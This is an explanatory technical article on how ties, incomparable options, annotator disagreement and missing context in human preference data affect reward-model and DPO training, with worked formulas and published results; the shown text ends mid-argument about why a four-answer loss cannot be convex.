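# Representing incomplete and ambiguous human preference data for reward-model training

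## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down. For example, most people can say which of two pieces of advice they prefer, though nobody has a formula for how good a piece of advice is. Developers ask annotators to make many such choices between responses. They then train a separate model, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score that fits those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

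The usual way to turn human comparisons into a reward model treats every choice as a clear verdict from a typical, fully informed person. Real judgements often fall short of that in several ways, which need different treatment in the data.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its present form comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to written instructions with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF is now one of several training stages. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers also fine-tune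 models on example answers and use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. They use RLHF for qualities that can't be checked mechanically, such as style and subtle preferences.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an exercise plan, and the chatbot generates two. Plan A is a four-day gym programme built around barbell lifts, and plan B is three short home sessions a week. An annotator reads both and picks one.

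The form of the question varies. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in the same book, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early language-model work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to pick a winner. The developers then reduced these graded answers to a binary label. The winner is only the better of the responses shown, so both exercise plans could be bad.

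The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and one response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, since one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what annotators judged. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty.

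*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same formula for human choices, but replaces the score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model.

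### The Bradley-Terry model

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A's chance of winning depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding five points to every score changes none of these, so a score has no meaning on its own. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

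Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the annotator chose A and A's reward exceeds B's by Δ, the loss on that pair is −ln σ(Δ). The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, close to zero when A's is much higher, and large when B's is much higher.

Now let ten annotators compare the exercise plans, and let six choose A. The average loss over the ten votes is:

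L(Δ) = −0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(Δ))

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6. The reward model therefore does best on this pair by predicting the vote share, which makes the fitted reward gap the log-odds of that share, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A *soft label* records the share of annotators who chose each response, here 0.6 and 0.4. Entering the ten votes as separate rows has the same effect, except that the pair gets ten times the weight. A *hard label* records one winner. If the developer takes a majority vote, the label is "A" and the loss becomes −ln σ(Δ), which keeps falling as the gap Δ grows. At a gap of 3, the hard-label loss is only 0.05, although the reward model is predicting that 95% of people would choose A. The soft-label loss at that gap is 1.25, against 0.67 at the correct gap of 0.41. In practice,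 the gap does not grow without limit, because the same network has to fit many other pairs and developers usually stop after one pass through the data. But a 6–4 vote still gets the same majority label as a 10–0 vote.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems use majority labels anyway and treat the split as noise. Often there is no split to keep. To limit costs, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each InstructGPT comparison, even though it found that its annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. With one vote per pair, the exercise plans are labelled "A" or "B" depending on who happened to receive them. The reward model can still end up near 0.6, but only by averaging over many similar pairs.

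The choice between hard and soft labels has a less clear effect in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models with each kind of label on four datasets that have several votes per pair. Soft labels produced smaller reward gaps, but neither kind was consistently more accurate. For a small Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, hard labels gave higher accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower accuracy on another, PPE-P (57.1% against 59.3%). The disadvantage of hard labels is clearer in calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. On PPE-P, the hard-label model's Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.295, against 0.236 with soft labels. On RewardBench, however,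 the hard-label model had the slightly better Brier score.

Errors in the reward gap Δ matter because reinforcement learning magnifies them. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the language model producing A rather than B by exp(Δ/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by about 58. If the two plans were equally likely before training, the language model would then produce A about 58 times as often as B, even though the vote was only 6–4. So a soft label preserves the disagreement in the reward model but doesn't ensure that the language model's output reflects it.

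### What the formula takes for granted

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out three assumptions behind RLHF: people have a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the truth when people differ. They accept that these assumptions are a reasonable approximation for many tasks, particularly where one response is clearly better. The formula leaves out information that can matter in harder cases.

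The probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to 1, so the model has no outcome for "equal" or "cannot say", although some versions add a separate outcome for ties. The early robot experiments let annotators give either answer. The researchers stored "equally good" as a soft label of one half for each option and left out the pairs that people could not compare.

**All comparisons share a single scale of value, so reward gaps add up.** If 60% of people prefer plan A to plan B, and 60% prefer B to plan C, the formula fixes the share who prefer A to C at 69%, even if people's actual choices between A and C differ. It also rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to people using different criteria for different comparisons. For example, plan A might beat B on results, B might beat C on convenience, and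 C might beat A on cost.

**Disagreement is noise.** On this view, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting choices are noisy measurements of one shared truth. Some of the variation is of this kind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (74% against 59%). The Bradley-Terry model predicts that pattern, but with only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the difference could be chance.

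The plain formula also assumes that people almost never make mistakes when one response is far better. The robot researchers thought people make mistakes at a constant rate however easy the question is, so they included a 10% chance of a random answer. Doing the same for the exercise plans raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.45 with the same votes.

The annotator and the reward model can both lack relevant information, although the formula assumes they have it. The formula contains a prompt and two responses, but nothing about who is judging or why the user asked. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) argue in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model almost always lacks something that influenced the choice. OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, but the contractors could not see the setting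 in which a response would appear.

### Six ways the data fall short

The exercise plans can illustrate each of the problems that follow from these assumptions.

- A *tie*, or indifference, is a judgement that two responses are equally good. The annotator would be just as happy with the gym programme as with the home sessions.
- *Incomparability* is a judgement that neither response is better and that they are not equal either, usually because each wins on a different criterion. Plan A builds more strength, plan B is easier to keep up, and the annotator has no way of trading one against the other.
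- A *missing judgement* is a pair for which the dataset holds no usable answer. The annotator knows nothing about barbell training and skips the question, or the developer throws the answer away.
- *Disagreement* means that different annotators choose differently. Six pick plan A and four pick plan B, for reasons that could be anything from carelessness to a different idea of what exercise is for.
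- *Hidden context* is anything that affected the judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The six who chose plan A all go to a gym and the other four do not, but the dataset does not record who goes to a gym.
- *Withheld context* is a fact on which the right judgement depends but which the annotator was not shown. The user is recovering from knee surgery, and nobody told the annotators.

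Several of these can be true of the same pair. For instance, disagreement is a pattern in the labels, and hidden context is one possible explanation of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues model hidden context by letting the value of a response depend on a hidden variable z as well as on the response. The data then show only an average over z. If gym-goers always choose plan A, everyone else always chooses plan B, and 60% of annotators go to a gym, the soft label is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if every annotator were unsure and leaned slightly towards A. The hidden variable could also be the date or the instructions the annotator was following, as when developers merge comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness.

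Hidden context and withheld context call for different remedies. Hidden context has already shaped the labels, so a developer who records it can give it to the reward model. Withheld context may not show up in the labels. All ten annotators could choose the barbell programme, giving a soft label of 1.0, even though it is the wrong plan for someone with a healing knee. Recording more about the annotators would not help, because none of them knew about the surgery. Both problems occur when annotators guess at withheld context, such as the user's condition, because their guesses become hidden context. One annotator imagines a keen athlete and picks plan A, another imagines a nervous beginner and picks plan B, and the dataset records only their votes.

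## Ties and indifference

A tie between the two exercise plans is still a useful judgement, because it means that they should get nearly the same score. Since the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for ties, a developer can add one, count each tie as half a win for both sides, throw the tied pairs away, or never offer the option. Annotation guidelines typically rule ties out, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. These choices lead to different reward gaps, even when the annotators' opinions are identical. ("I cannot compare these" is a separate answer.)

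### Adding a third outcome

Suppose an annotator senses the true reward gap Δ plus some random error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator picks A whenever the sensed difference is above zero, however slight it is. Rao and Kupper argued in 1967 that some judges' perception is too blunt to register small differences, so they added a threshold. The annotator picks A if the sensed difference is above ln θ, picks B if it is below −ln θ, and otherwise declares a tie:

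P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − ln θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−Δ − ln θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Larger values of θ produce more ties. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is a third when θ = 2 and a half when θ = 3.

Suppose θ = 2 and the true reward gap is 1 in favour of plan A. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, A wins with probability σ(1 − 0.69) = 0.58 and loses with probability σ(−1 − 0.69) = 0.16. The remaining 0.27 is the probability of a tie (the three figures add up to 1 before rounding). In training, the loss on a tied pair is −ln P(tie), which is lowest when the two rewards are equal.

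Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold changes the odds among people who do express a preference. In the example those odds are 3.7 to 1, whereas Bradley-Terry gives 2.7 to 1 for the same gap. Davidson wanted to keep the Bradley-Terry odds, exp(Δ), among decisive votes. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. This gives:

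P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ) + 2ν exp(−Δ/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−Δ/2) × P(A preferred)

Here ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives Bradley-Terry. With ν = 0.5, equal responses tie a third of the time, as they do in the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2. The two models then differ mainly on unequal responses. At a gap of 4, the probability of a tie is 3% in the Rao-Kupper model and 12% in the Davidson model. An annotator who skims two very different responses and calls them equal therefore distorts a Davidson fit less than a Rao-Kupper fit.

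The half-win shortcut gives each response in a tied pair a soft label of one half, as the early robot experiments did, and keeps the ordinary loss, so it needs no extra parameter. As under Rao-Kupper and Davidson, the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the score gap is zero, but its slope away from zero differs. At a gap of 1, the slope is 0.23 with the half-win label, 0.42 under Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) and 0.16 under Davidson (ν = 0.5).

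The shortcut also affects the gap the reward model learns. For each tie model, the table shows the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would recover from unlimited votes on a pair whose true gap is 1.

| | If annotators follow Rao-Kupper (θ = 2) | If annotators follow Davidson (ν = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A wins / B wins / tie | 0.58 / 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.19 / 0.31 |
| Fitted gap, each tie counted as half a win | 0.90 | 0.66 |
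| Fitted gap, tie votes discarded | 1.31 | 1.00 |

If the Davidson model is right, discarding tie votes doesn't change the gap, while the half-win label shrinks it by a third. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, the two shortcuts distort the gap in opposite directions, and the half-win label distorts it less. So the better shortcut depends on how people arrive at ties. The experiments described below don't show this, because none of them fits both models to ties that people reported.

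### When indifferent annotators have to choose

Most preference data comes from forced choice, in which annotators must pick a winner. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects the reward gap, assuming that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose with equal probability when indifferent.

In the example, half of the 0.27 who are indifferent choose A, so A's share rises from 0.58 to 0.71. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is the log-odds of that share, ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.90, while the true gap is 1.

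To get the general formula, write u for exp(Δ). The Rao-Kupper probabilities become P(A) = u/(u + θ) and P(B) = 1/(1 + θu). Splitting the ties evenly leaves the difference between the two sides at P(A) − P(B), so the odds of choosing A are (1 + P(A) − P(B)) / (1 − P(A) + P(B)). Substituting the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives the fitted gap:

fitted gap = Δ − ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)u) / (1 + θ² + 2θu) ]

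The subtracted term always moves the fitted gap towards zero, and its size never exceeds ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. With θ = 2 and Δ = 1, the term is 0.10.

The bias approaches the bound only when the gap is large, where it matters least. For close pairs (small Δ), the proportional shrinkage is more informative. The fitted gap is roughly 4θ/(1 + θ)² times the true gap, or 89% of it for θ = 2 and 56% for θ = 5. A coin toss has the same average effect as half a win for each side, so the half-win label has exactly the same bias and only removes the randomness of individual tosses.

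The fitted gap always has the same sign as the true gap and grows with it, so with enough data, forced choice would leave the ranking of the two exercise plans unchanged and only understate the difference. The gap shrinks proportionally more for close calls than for clear ones, which gives reinforcement learning a weaker signal on close calls. The assumption that indifferent annotators choose at random is more worrying. If they tend to pick the longer response, for instance, the reward model will learn to reward length, and the formula doesn't cover that.

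Close calls seem to be common. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained ten Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses was between −0.6 and 2.94. In one pair, with an average gap of 0.003, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of programme the user wants.

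Each fitted gap corresponds to exactly one true gap, so a developer who knows θ can solve the equation for the true gap and recover 1 from a fitted gap of 0.90. At each training step, Liu and colleagues' algorithm computes the true gap implied by the reward model's current gap and puts that larger number into the ordinary loss.

Taken literally, this procedure seems to adjust the gap in the wrong direction. With 71% of votes for A, the loss is lowest when its input is 0.90. If that input is an enlarged version of the reward model's own gap, the model's gap settles at about 0.80, further from the true value of 1 than it would be without the enlargement. Recovering the true gap would require shrinking the model's gap before it enters the loss. θ is also hard to estimate from forced choices, because with one pair of responses per prompt, a flexible enough reward model can fit the votes equally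 well under any θ.

Liu and colleagues tried several values of θ with DPO on HH-RLHF. A 160-million-parameter language model chose the preferred response in 53.3% of test pairs with ordinary DPO and in 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO when the language model Llama was the judge, and 53.7% when Qwen was. Removing bias is unlikely to explain the accuracy gain, because converting fitted gaps into true ones cannot change which response scores higher. The altered loss may have suited a short training run on a small model.

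### Training with tied pairs

Most of the evidence on whether ties are worth collecting comes from DPO rather than from separate reward models, and most of it is based on ties that no person reported.

Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels, so they used Llama and Qwen to label whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labeled 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553. So few ties seem inconsistent with the value θ = 5 that they used, under which even a pair whose rewards differ by 1 should tie 58% of the time.

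They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a version with the Rao-Kupper formula. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties rose, and its win rate was well above 50% when the training data contained only ties. That last result is weak evidence about ordinary datasets, because ordinary DPO was learning from choices between near-equal responses, which are close to noise, while the tie-aware loss mostly kept the model near its starting point.

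Chen and colleagues ran a more informative comparison that also tested discarding the ties. They built two versions of DPO, DPO-RK with the Rao-Kupper formula and DPO-D with Davidson's, and assumed that equally good responses tie half the time (θ = 3, ν = 1). For Chinese-to-English translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

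They repeated the training with different values of the drift penalty β. The table gives each method's best BLEURT score and the smallest drift at which it reached that score. Drift is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output has moved from the starting model's.

| Training method | Best BLEURT score | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, ties discarded | 67.1 | 29 |
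| DPO, ties entered as wins for the slightly better translation | 66.6 | 18 |
| DPO-RK, with ties | 67.1 | 12 |
| DPO-D, with ties | 67.1 | 13 |

(The table omits one run with ties discarded. It scored 67.7, but by writing repetitive translations about three times too long.)

Recording ties as wins lowered quality slightly, which supports the common practice of discarding them. Keeping ties and using a suitable tie-aware formula gave the same quality as discarding them, with less than half the drift. Less drift leaves a model less room to exploit flaws in the score. However, the comparison may overstate the advantage of the tie-aware methods. When ties were discarded, the score had not started to fall at the largest β that Chen and colleagues tried, so a larger β might have reduced the drift there too.

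The pattern was less clear on summaries of Reddit posts. For each prompt, the researchers used a DPO-trained model to find the pair with the smallest reward gap and labeled that pair a tie. At a drift of about 10, DPO-D beat human-written summaries 67.2% of the time, against 63.7% for DPO with ties discarded. An automatic judge decided only 256 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points. The best win rate at any drift was 71.5% for both methods.

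The clearer benefit of ties was in the gaps themselves. Chen and colleagues checked their translation models on new tied pairs, and the average gap was close to zero for all of them. But at β = 0.5, the gaps of the model trained without ties had a standard deviation of 9.4, against 1.4 for DPO-RK. Since a gap of 3 already means 95% confidence, the model trained without ties was treating many near-identical translations as obvious wins or losses. Discarding ties removes the examples that would have taught it otherwise. (It also selects which comparisons the model sees, a problem in its own right.)

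In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method called Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization. It uses ternary labels (win, tie or loss) and the Rao-Kupper formula with θ of about 1.65. Their main training sets held 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores the responses, and they treated equal scores as ties. They raised the share of ties from 0 to 30% while keeping the dataset size constant, so each tie replaced a pair with a clear preference.

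TODO often beat DPO, even when the data contained no ties. Without ties, the language model Mistral-7B averaged 66.2% across six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with DPO and 71.0% with TODO. With 20% ties, TODO reached 71.2%. Nearly all of the advantage must therefore come from how TODO treats clear pairs, where its threshold requires a larger gap before the loss becomes small. The results were also erratic, with DPO averaging 66.2% with no ties, 70.6% with 10% ties, 70.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%. For Llama 3-8B, the best average with TODO was 71.1%, the same as before any preference training.

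Guo and colleagues also used human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses and can declare a tie. This is their only experiment with ties reported by people. The table shows how often the trained Mistral models ranked test pairs correctly, and their scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. In the datasets "with ties", 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 17% of the Chatbot Arena pairs were ties.

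| | DPO, no ties | DPO, with ties | TODO, no ties | TODO, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, MT-Bench | 5.94 | 5.55 | 5.85 | 5.96 |
| Chatbot Arena, accuracy | 77.5% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench | 5.50 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 5.83 |

A developer would want to compare discarding the ties and using DPO (first column) with keeping them and using TODO (last column). The two are nearly equal on UltraFeedback. On the human judgements, TODO with ties is ahead on both measures, which is encouraging because these are the ties that matter. But its lead in accuracy is one percentage point, about the size of the sampling error on a test set of 1,500 pairs, the number Guo and colleagues used for UltraFeedback.

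More recently, *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared excluding ties with giving them the half-win label and found no dependable benefit. It used preferences to train world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. In place of human annotators, a program compared two predictions and marked the one closer to the truth as better, or recorded a tie if both were equally far off. The experiments covered three puzzle environments, with 10,000 labels and five repeats of each run.

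Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried including ties with their own method, which asks for comparisons where the world model is most uncertain, and with a simpler one that chooses comparisons uniformly. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties cut the simpler method's prediction error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised their own method's error from 0.078 to 0.085. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it lowered their own method's error from 1.32 to 1.27 and barely changed the simpler method's error. Most of the differences were within the margins of error. They describe the effect as small and inconsistent, and they kept excluding ties by default.

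This result is limited evidence about language reward models, because the program's ties were exact and its preferences, unlike a person's, contained no noise. The experiment also tested only the half-win label, not the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula. Still, the result fits the other findings, in which tied pairs have not reliably made models better at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. The best evidence for using tied pairs is that they stop a model from assigning very different scores to outputs of equal quality. A tie option may also be useful to developers for reasons unrelated to training, since it helps show whether a split vote reflects indifference.

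### Testing whether equal answers get equal scores

Most benchmarks for reward models check only whether the better response scores higher, so they would miss this problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has a category for it called Ties. The researchers wrote its 102 prompts with some help from AI models, and each prompt has several equally correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

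The score for the category combines two checks, whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one and whether the margin between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" scores of 5.0 and 4.5, and the incorrect answer "brown" 2.0. The margin between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the incorrect one is 2.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both checks. If "green" scored only 3.0, the model would still pass the first check but fail the second, because the spread of 2.0 would exceed the margin of 1.0.

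The published results show a wide range. These are some of the scores out of 100 from Malik and colleagues' table of the leading models:

| Model | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Allen Institute reward model, Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
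| Allen Institute reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best overall score was well behind the leader on Ties, so the category measures something that the other categories only partly measure. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Malik and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with one winner and one loser. Its performance suggests that a reward model can learn to score equal answers fairly alike without tie labels, at least when the answers are short and plainly correct, such as the name of a colour.

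These scores date from 2025, and several newer studies of reward models don't update them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) both drop the category because their experiments need exactly one correct response per prompt. In its main comparison, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a single overall RewardBench 2 score for each model. The omission is unfortunate in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, which studies whether reward models' probabilities can be trusted, because equally correct answers are a natural test of that.

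Even a perfect score on Ties would not guarantee that a language model varies its answers. The test compares the spread with the margin but does not limit the spread itself. In the passing example, "red" scored 0.5 more than "green". With β at 0.1, optimal reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148.

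## Options that cannot be ranked

An annotator who declines to choose between exercise plans A and B may find them incomparable rather than equally good, because A is better for strength and B is more convenient. In that case, recording a tie would train the reward model to score the plans equally, even though the annotator never judged them equal.

### The small-improvement test

A developer can distinguish indifference from an inability to rank two options by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the developer adds a free session with a trainer to plan A, creating A+, and the annotator agrees that A+ is better than A. If the annotator considered A and B equally good, they would also have to prefer A+ to B. If they still can't choose between A+ and B, they were not indifferent between A and B.

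The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (revised 2025) illustrates the argument with philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

Not every philosopher accepts the conclusion. Some think the careers do have a ranking but the person doesn't know it. John Broome and others think "better" is vague and has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they are still comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". A developer doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, because none of these views makes "equal" an accurate record of what the annotator reported. But it does matter in practice whether the annotator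 simply lacks knowledge, since more information could then resolve the comparison.

Real answers are noisy, so one refusal to choose is weak evidence, but the test also works with frequencies. Suppose one person, asked many times, picks A over B half the time and A+ over A 80% of the time. If answers depend only on the reward gap, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model and the tie models, A+ should also beat B 80% of the time. A rate close to 50% would be evidence against a single score. The answers have to come from one person, because disagreement between people produces the same pattern. If half the annotators always want the gym and half never do, A+ beats A every time and beats B only half the time.

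### Utility without completeness

Decision theorists call the assumption that people can rank any two options *completeness*. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state it as follows, with p ≽ q meaning that p is at least as good as q:

For all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.

The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options A and B, a person finds A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent. The axiom rules out incomparable options, for which neither holds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that completeness and three other axioms about choices between gambles imply a single utility function, whose expected value the person acts to maximise. A reward model's single score serves as that function.

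*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory that drops the completeness axiom. Aumann considered this axiom perhaps the most questionable because, in his view, it not only describes real people inaccurately, as the others do, but is also hard to accept as a standard for ideally rational people. In a later correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

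Without completeness, a set of utility functions replaces the single one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that such a set exists under the remaining standard axioms, given a technical condition on the prizes. For the exercise plans, the set could contain one function for strength and one for convenience. Plan C is a short gym programme on the far side of town.

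| | Strength | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 3 |
| Plan B | 3 | 5 |
| Plan C | 3 | 1 |

One plan beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Plan A beats plan C on both. Plan B also beats plan C, because it is equally good for strength and more convenient. Neither A nor B beats the other, and raising A's strength to 5.5 doesn't change that, just as the small-improvement test requires. A ranking with gaps of this kind is a *partial order*. (Conditional preference networks, which record preferences that hold only in stated circumstances, also produce partial orders.)

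A person can have several utilities and still be able to compare every pair of options. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that when preferences are complete but violate the continuity axiom, the utilities form an ordered list. Options are compared on the first utility, and on the second only if they tie on the first. Someone who puts safety before everything else ranks options this way. An annotator torn between strength and convenience has no such priority, and so may be unable to rank the options.

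### A model with four answers

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, July 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model to four answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. The paper applies the extended model to sequences of actions, but the same formula can describe comparisons of chatbot responses.

Take the difference in utility between the two options on each criterion. Let S be the sum of these differences. Let D be their dispersion, the square root of the sum of their squared distances from their mean. Each answer gets a score:

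- better: S/2
- worse: −S/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γD + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. α sets how readily the annotator answers "equal", β sets how readily they answer "incomparable", and γ sets how much more likely "incomparable" becomes when the criteria conflict. With a single criterion, D is always zero, and if the annotator also never answers "incomparable", the formula reduces to Davidson's tie model.

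In this example, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. Plan A differs from plan B by (2, −2), so S is 0 and D is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.9, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.9/20.6, or 0.82. Plan A differs from plan C by (2, 2), so D is 0, S/2 is 2, and the probability of "better" is 0.73.

| Pair | Differences | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
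|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| A and C | (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| B and C | (0, 4) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Two identical plans | (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

If the developer kept only the "better" and "worse" answers, comparing A with B would give a reward gap of zero, the same as comparing two identical plans. The four answers distinguish these cases and also reproduce the small-improvement pattern. A version of plan A that scores one point higher on both criteria beats A with probability 0.47 but beats B with probability only 0.13, and it remains incomparable with B with probability 0.78.

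The third row of the table shows a defect, since "incomparable" is the most likely answer even though plan B is at least as good as plan C on both criteria. This happens because dispersion measures how uneven the differences are, whether or not they point in opposite directions. Drago and colleagues show that with two criteria, γ must be below about 0.71 for "better" to be more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option dominates. Lowering γ to 0.5 raises the probability of "better" to 0.56 for B against C and reduces that of "incomparable" to 0.31, but it also reduces the probability of "incomparable" to 0.53 for A against B. With three criteria, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value satisfies both this requirement and the basic conditions that follow.

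### Why the loss cannot be convex

The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the reward gap, meaning its curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. A convex loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more criteria, no model with four possible answers ("better", "worse", "equal" and "incomparable") can have a convex loss for every answer if it also meets some modest conditions. "Equal" must be the most likely answer when the differences between the options are close to zero. "Better" or "worse" must be most likely when one option is far ahead on every criterion, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on different criteria.

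The difficulty is that the loss is not convex, as the example shows. At differences of (2, −2) and (−2, 2), "incomparable" has probability 0.82, so the loss on that answer is 0.20. At the midpoint, (0, 0), its probability is 0.22 and the loss is 1.54, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

To see why no other formula escapes, follow the line of differences (x, −x) from very negative to very positive x.

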